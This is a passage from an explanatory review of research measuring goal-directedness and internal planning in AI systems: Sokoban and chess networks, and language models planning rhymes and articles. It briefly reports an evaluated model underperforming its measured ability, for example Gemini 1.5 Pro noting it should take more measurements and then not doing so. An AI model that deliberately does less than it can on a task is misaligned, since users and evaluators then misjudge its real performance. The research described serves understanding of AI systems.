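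MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. They suggest recalculating it after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent by how it adapts when the effects of its actions change. Installing the faster heater, for instance, could give the switch and the simulating controller different scores. A low score is also ambiguous, since the system may be pursuing something the observer did not think to measure.

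### Separating effort from ability

A system may also score badly because it is incapable and not because it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring a model's abilities first. Their score is:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance expected from its abilities − random performance)

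In one task, a language model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. The model's score is its improvement over random towers divided by the simulated builder's improvement. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17.5 cm and the model's towers 17 cm, the model would score 2/2.5, or 0.8.

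Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded. None was fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level predicted from its abilities.

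The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score captures a fairly stable trait. But using the score means assuming that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. A model that was equally careless on both would seem low in ability but fully committed. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers, in which case taking few measurements could serve a different goal.

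Other tests assess whether a system keeps its goal when something interferes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one such test, the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026. Its lowest level of purpose is "purely reactive" behaviour, and the next is for systems that can restate a goal but are easily redirected from it. However, stability alone does not show purpose, because even a simple device such as a barometer switch cannot be redirected by argument.

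### Looking for goals inside networks

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness. In small decision problems with ten states and four actions, they generated some policies at random and others by choosing random rewards and working out the best policy for them. A policy's score is how many times as likely the second method is to produce it as the first. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from the second method, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The most useful clue was that optimised policies tended to stay in the same state less often.

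Xu and Rivera then applied a similar idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, correcting either every token of each text or only one random token. A token is a word or part of one. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell them apart, and it still ranked them correctly on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat correction on few tokens as similar to having rewards in only a few states, which should favour policies that look further ahead. But the classifier may have detected only how the copies were trained, and the experiment didn't show that one copy pursued a goal more than another.

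In a simpler test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in policies for a taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that such a classifier is hard to check without an independent way to tell which systems are goal-directed.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model's behaviour and internal activity together. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text mazes and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference.

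When the maze contained a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training texts to associate keys with progress in games. Scoring the model on reaching the goal square would count these moves as errors, but a search over unknown goals might find that the goal "collect keys" predicts them.

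The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before it began its written reasoning. The reconstruction placed the goal within about two squares of its true position on average, but showed the walls poorly. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model sometimes pursued the goal sensibly using a mistaken map. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87% against 82.5% for the reconstruction.

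Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, and 42% using activity from before. With the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could detect only the general direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

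These results do not show that the map or the plan caused the moves. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read it, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the symbols that spelled out the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activity at the maze symbols is close to giving the model a different maze, so it reveals little about which internal state guides the choice.

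### Whether any measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their objections use MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, a searching mouse and a wandering mouse get the same score. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that measuring ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help in theory. But in both cases the best possible performance equals random performance, so Everitt and colleagues' formula would divide zero by zero. Some situations therefore give the test no evidence about a goal, so its result there does not show that the mouse has none.

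Their objection about granularity is more fundamental. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and every added detail defines another goal that fits the same run. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that may want a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the big yellow one and a small pink one. A grid containing all three cheeses would distinguish these goals. But an experimenter can run only a limited number of tests, and some pairs of goals will always lead to the same behavior in all of them.

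Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would show how goal-directed it is, because systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that a probe could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against probing in general, because most probes read a network's activity as it runs, not its weights. Networks that do the same task with very different weights may have more similar activity.

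They conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar view by arguing that an observer must first decide where the system ends, what counts as causing its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

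Dennett's own work offers a position between these. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that the things we pick out in everyday descriptions can be real patterns. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, explains that on this account a pattern is real because it allows someone to compress the data. McAllister, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, similarly calls a pattern an objective feature of the data that becomes significant only when an observer picks it out.

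Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures this kind of compression. A record of 1,000 choices between left and right normally takes 1,000 bits. If a mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten, someone who knows where the cheese was each time can store the record in about 469 bits. This saves 531 bits, or 0.531 bits per choice, which equals the score of 0.37 nats per choice. Anyone who compares the choices with the cheese's location can find this saving, though an observer who never considers the cheese will miss it. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame can measure the same speed.

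Describing a system by its goal has to save more than a mechanical description would, or the goal adds nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes a related point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. A physiological description would probably not reveal what these behaviours have in common, but "it is looking for food" does. By this standard, a goal adds little to the description of a thermostat, because one simple mechanism already accounts for everything it does.

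This reply makes the score objective once the observer has chosen the variables, the possible goals and the baseline, but it does not determine which choices are right.

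## Future moves represented inside game-playing networks

A goal-directedness score cannot distinguish a planner from a set of fixed rules that makes the same moves, but researchers can look inside a neural network for a plan. The best-studied cases are networks that play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. None of these networks has a built-in world model or search procedure.

### Planning judged by behaviour

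In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on this game by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses only the rewards the network receives. DRC takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move. It also keeps a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. In the main version, three layers update this memory in turn, and this sequence, called a tick, runs three times before each move.

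Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects and not by its mechanism. They point out that a network could learn to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it. They looked for three signs:

- A planner should cope with new situations. DRC solved 99% of levels that it had not trained on, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate possible futures. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%.
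- A planner should learn from few examples. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.
- A planner should benefit from time to think. When the researchers held DRC still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

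Learned rules of thumb could produce all three signs. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" works for any layout and any number of boxes. DRC applies the same connections at every square, so it could learn such a rule for the whole board from relatively few levels. Extra time might help only because information needs several ticks to spread across the grid.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a later study of a DRC network, found that the extra time helped the network avoid short-sighted moves that made a level unsolvable. The benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so if the network was searching, it was not searching as A\* does.

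### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC network for evidence of their three conditions, that it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They first had to guess what a plan would consist of. They chose two pieces of information about each square of an 8 by 8 board:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
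- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will next do so

Each square has one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then one square down, the first two squares on the box's path have the value "right" and the third has "down". These values describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after watching it finish the level.

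They then trained probes to predict the values from the network's activity. The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. Since a probe might compute the route itself, they also trained baseline probes on the board alone. These did far worse, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board. Adding the surrounding squares to the input greatly improved the baseline probes but hardly helped the network probes, which suggests that the network stores each direction at the square it concerns.

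The probes' combined outputs formed a map of arrows that changed from tick to tick. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels, a chain first followed a short but impossible route and then switched to a longer one. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

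The changes of route are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions, because it comes from selected examples and a probe can show that a route changed but not why. The network also formed plans when playing levels unlike any in its training, including some where walls appeared or disappeared, which a stored list of routes for familiar boards would not explain.

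### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the arrows cause the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half the levels, the agent chose where to walk, and in the other half it chose where to push a box. Without interference, the agent took the short route. The researchers then altered the network's activity by adding the pattern that the probe associated with "never" on the short route, and the pattern for the long route's first direction at the start of that route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

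For comparison, they added patterns from untrained probes with random weights. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, though some worked far more often than others. Disturbing the short route is apparently sometimes enough to divert the agent. The clearest result is therefore the box test in the third layer, where random patterns almost never worked. The researchers specified only the first step of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the new plan.

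Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during early training. The more clearly a copy represented the arrows, the more extra levels it solved when given more time to compute. We would expect this if planning caused the benefit, although both measures might have risen just because the network was getting better at the game.

### How the network builds a route

A probe can read a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in another DRC network. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, and they found that 59 of these store parts of routes. For example, one number might be high wherever the agent will push a box to the right. They call the grid of one such number's values across all squares a path channel.

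The network builds a route for a box roughly as follows:

1. Connections from the image of the board activate the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other connections extend each chain, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a chain from growing. The same connections that extend a chain can carry these values back along it and erase it, leaving room for another route.
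4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. A further set of channels picks out the next move at the agent's own position.

This mechanism may explain why thinking time helps. If a box is eight squares from its target and each chain grows by one square per tick, a single chain would take eight ticks to cover the distance, while two chains growing towards each other would meet after four. In either case, longer routes take more ticks, and an agent that moves before the chains meet may push a box the wrong way.

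Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by repeatedly erasing their stored values, which forced the network to recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference. The researchers also edited the channels for box movements to make the agent take a different move, which worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

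The connections that extend a route contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The network evaluates routes more simply than the simulating heating controller, which compares complete schedules. It keeps a route that links a box to a target, and drops one that runs into an obstacle or is weaker than a competing route.

The network usually chooses short routes because their chains meet first, and the researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The network doesn't choose by predicting each route's total penalty. Training penalised every step, but the values in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer. Even so, the researchers call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The term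 fits how the network finds routes to targets, but its choice between routes depends partly on how fast chains grow, whereas an ordinary planner would explicitly compare the routes' penalties.

The analysis is incomplete because 21 of the channels have no clear interpretation, but the main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

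### Two studies from 2026

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans and how the plans guide behaviour. Du and Chung had divided the 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues into separate findings, and the agents, working without internet access, recovered 75.8% of them on average. The agents did best at finding information with probes and worse at showing how the plans formed or affected behaviour, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. The language models behind the agents may have seen the 2025 paper in training, so this is not an independent replication.

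Both sets of Sokoban experiments changed what the network represented about its own future actions, whereas *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) changed driving models' predictions about other vehicles. When the researchers edited a model's internal activity so that another vehicle's predicted path overlapped with the model's own, the model often changed its plan. Restoring the original prediction often restored a suitable plan. A model trained to copy recorded driving changed its route or slowed down fairly reliably but had trouble speeding up, while one trained by reinforcement learning responded more evenly. These models therefore use predictions of events they do not control, which are more like the front in the heated-room example than a Sokoban route is.

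### The move after next in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network without the search. The network receives one position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. A similar network playing this way reached a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

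Like the Sokoban network, Leela keeps separate activity for each square. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead to the checkmate, its activity at h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6, even though the knight never moves to h4.

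To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a much weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activity at a single square with the activity from the altered position. At layer 10, doing this at the third move's destination had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

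Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries this information back to the first move. A transformer such as Leela moves information between squares through components called attention heads. In one head, a single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in Leela, controls how much information passes from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a probability from 50% to 18%.

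Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as the knight or the rook. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that made that move from carrying information away from its destination square. If the third move was a rook move, for instance, they blocked the rook heads. Blocking the heads had a similarly large effect in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that Leela uses them to work out what a piece would do after it arrived.

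A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela had learned.

### Which positions the evidence covers

Chess positions often have a familiar pattern that suggests a good move without any look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore removed every puzzle in which a small, weak network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the moves the player had to find. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%. The reply had to be predictable so that there would be a single third move for a probe to detect.

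The filtering kept 22,500 of about 900,000 puzzles, or 2.5%. The 92% accuracy therefore applies only to difficult positions that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play. Removing the easy puzzles makes simple rules of thumb a less likely explanation, but a large network may have learned patterns that a small one could not.

The filter also kept a higher share of sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece to gain something later. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker when the reply landed on a different square. In those puzzles, cutting the connection between the destinations of the third and first moves had less effect than cutting all the other connections in the same attention head.

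Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines and found similar limits. Probes could predict the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed. The head seemed to respond to this pattern whether the pattern began at the first move or later in the line. The mechanism can apply to many positions, but it also resembles a learned pattern, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

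Planning also requires considering alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz selected positions where Leela gave two first moves almost equal probability, each with its own continuation. Disturbing the activity at the destination square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. The probability of a first move therefore depends partly on what could follow it and what could follow the alternative.

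Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, compared how a newer Leela network processes candidate moves. They broke its activity down into many simpler features and identified the 100 that most affected each of its two top-ranked moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% in positions where the network clearly favoured one move. The network seems to process rival moves largely in parallel. Part of this separation probably comes from its design, because it calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

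Another result raises doubts about how general look-ahead is in chess networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a different network, rated 2750 without search, falls closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The pieces still move as before, so a player that relied mainly on calculating consequences should lose less strength. The network must owe much of its strength to familiarity with ordinary positions.

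Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level. Raising that level shifted the network's processing towards later layers, but the shift was no larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one. If the network played better by using one more layer to calculate each further move, the shift should have been larger for the longer checkmates. However, Litman did not measure how far ahead the network looked.

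### Solutions that the network finds and does not play

Leela sometimes represents the winning line but plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and read off the move it would choose if its processing stopped after any given layer. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but no longer did at the final layer. Using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

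The look-ahead mechanism still works in positions where the network's earlier layers find the right move but the network chooses another. The researchers repeated the main experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these positions to test whether look-ahead had failed and the earlier layers had found the right move by luck. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Disturbing the third move's destination still made the correct first move less likely, as did cutting the connection between that square and the first move's destination.

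The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3%, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Its later layers also favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which outweighed its look-ahead result. To test this, they changed activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

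That result supports their explanation but does not prove it. Most of these puzzles reward aggression, so any push towards aggressive play might help. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. With the change, the network solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less, so the direction of the change mattered.

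The late layers also improve the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. Favoring safe moves may help the network in ordinary games but hurt it in rare positions that call for a sacrifice. Leela's network is trained to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the correct move, so the network was not trained to make these mistakes.

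Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. Suppressing the feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 90.6%. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence, though the evidence comes from a detailed study of one position.

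### Must a system act on its prediction?

The forgotten puzzles are a problem for any criterion that requires a system to act on what it predicts. If the criterion applies to each decision separately, Leela meets it in the puzzles it solves and fails it in the forgotten ones, although the same look-ahead mechanism operates in both. Someone who saw only its moves might conclude that Leela had not looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles.

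A weaker criterion would require only that the prediction influence the choice. Leela meets it even in the forgotten puzzles. In one of them, cutting the connection from the third move's destination lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. But if Leela always plays its most probable move, such a change doesn't affect what it plays, so a criterion that always accepted this kind of influence would count predictions that never affected behaviour.

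A more reasonable requirement is that the prediction decides the action in some identifiable range of situations. Leela's look-ahead meets this requirement in many of the solved puzzles, where disturbing the look-ahead can make the network abandon the winning move. The forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead does not always control the network's behaviour, but they do not show that it is absent. Similarly, the value of the food affected the amphetamine-treated rats' visits to the food tray but not their lever pressing.

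Whether Leela acts on its predictions also depends on whether the system is taken to be the network alone or the full chess engine. Besides choosing moves, Leela's network estimates who is likely to win from a given position. When Sandmann and colleagues gave it the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the correct one higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, even though it had chosen the other move. The full engine compares resulting positions as it searches, and with enough search it plays the correct move in these puzzles. The engine can therefore act on a prediction that the network alone represents but overrides in the same position.

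## Future words represented inside language models

Leela's network chooses a chess move partly by working out moves that could follow it. Poets also have to look ahead, because the start of a line limits how it can end. A poet who wants to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" should begin the second line with words that can lead to "rabbit". Language models can also write rhyming couplets, although they learn to predict the next token and produce text one token at a time. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model represents a later word before writing it, and whether that representation shapes the words in between.

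### Why a next-word predictor might prepare later words

A language model computes some internal activity at each token. It uses this activity to predict the next token, and it can read the same activity again when it predicts later ones. Training therefore adjusts each calculation for the sake of later predictions too. If ℓⱼ is the error of the prediction made at position j, training changes the calculation at position i to reduce:

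ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

Here n is the last position in the text. A calculation that doesn't help predict the next token can still be useful if it reduces one of the later terms.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a model's earlier activity could help with later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something it does not need yet because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what the next word requires, and this happens to help with later words too. For instance, a model that recognises a text as a recipe can use that fact for the next word and for much later ones.

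To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, in which errors on later tokens could not change the calculations at earlier positions. A myopic network can leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching, so any advantage an ordinary network has over it measures pre-caching.

The first task was an artificial one that rewards pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current number, x. With probability p, it must instead add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them later. Ordinary networks learned to do this even when p was 1%, so that about 90% of the sines were never used. These networks had an error of 0.10, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

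The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. The researchers used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its average error was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token scored 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore reduced the error by about 2.05 nats, and pre-caching accounted for only about 0.12 of that, so most of what this network carried forward was breadcrumbs. In further tests on models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

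### What a probe can find

Breadcrumbs and pre-caching would both let a probe predict later words, so a successful probe does not show that a model prepared anything. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat successful probing as evidence of planning. They trained probes on the activity of models that had read a prompt but not yet written anything. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some tests used models with up to 72 billion.

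The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer would follow an explanation
- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model would judge a statement correctly

All six predictions beat chance, including on prompts from a different collection. The probes also predicted a response's length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activity the probes read influences the response.

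The model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass this test without planning anything. Several of the six properties may also be predictable without planning. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe may predict length just by detecting the kind of request. It may also predict a wrong answer from signs that the question is hard, much as a teacher can often tell which exam questions a student will get wrong without the student planning the mistakes.

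Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result by intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. On Llama-3-8B, their probe predicted the animal about as well as in the original study, which had also used that model. They then replaced all the activity at the last token of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually still appeared.

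A plan stored elsewhere in the prompt could have survived this replacement, but the information the probe read was rarely enough to determine which animal the model named. The words before the animal also gave little indication of which one was coming. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but many other animals can be small and curious.

A probe's success at one point in a text tells us more if probes do worse elsewhere. Ma and Rui found that, in ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. At the end of a couplet's first line, probes predicted the rhyming word far better, although it was also about eight tokens ahead on average. The models therefore hold information about the rhyme at that point that they do not hold about equally distant tokens in ordinary text.

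### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model uses such information comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute breaks that part's activity into 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how these features affect one another and the model's words, then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

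Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Tracing showed that the comparison disappeared because the "rabbit" features promote other features that lead to phrases such as "like a". The planned word had influenced the line's structure as well as its ending.

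The researchers also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This made the model end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Of the tokens they tried, the change had this effect only at the line break, so the choice seems to depend on activity there.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with the "green" feature added and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with the "rabbit" feature added. In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

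Adding a feature shows that the model can write towards a word someone else chose, but not that it normally works this way. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it does, because the model had activated that feature by itself. It is uncertain how common the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features.

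### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned this case into a definition of latent planning with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that:

1. causes the model to write that word or concept (forward planning)
2. causes the model to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning).

The second condition excludes many cases that meet the first. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". But the model would write "is" even without representing "Austin", so the representation did not affect the words leading up to "Austin". Haiku's couplet meets the second condition because the representation of "rabbit" led the model to write "like a" first.

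They tested the definition on Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The simplest test requires looking only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", and it can choose "an" over "a" only if it already has some information about the noun. Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects in the test set, 105 called for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

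The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did that. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better on "an", but only models with at least 14 billion parameters got it right reliably. The smaller models sometimes got the earlier word wrong even when they could work out the later one. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could calculate how many animals were left but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

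Features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the article. The researchers tested whether these features mattered in two ways:

- In examples that a model got right, they set the features to zero. The correct article became less likely when it was "an".
- In examples that a model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. "An" became much more likely where it was correct, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help.

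Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". The models write "a" by default, so they need information about the upcoming noun only when the correct article is "an".

The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that writing "an" is just the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears with "there is 1 dog", which nobody would expect a model to store as one word. The "accountant" feature apparently promotes "an" through intermediate features that choose the article, rather than directly. When they froze all the other features, so that only the direct effect remained, changing the "accountant" feature did far less.

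This ability does not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender, no Qwen-3 model got "la" right more than about 60% of the time. The models had far fewer features for the coming noun in this test, and changing them had little effect.

### Couplets without a plan for the whole line

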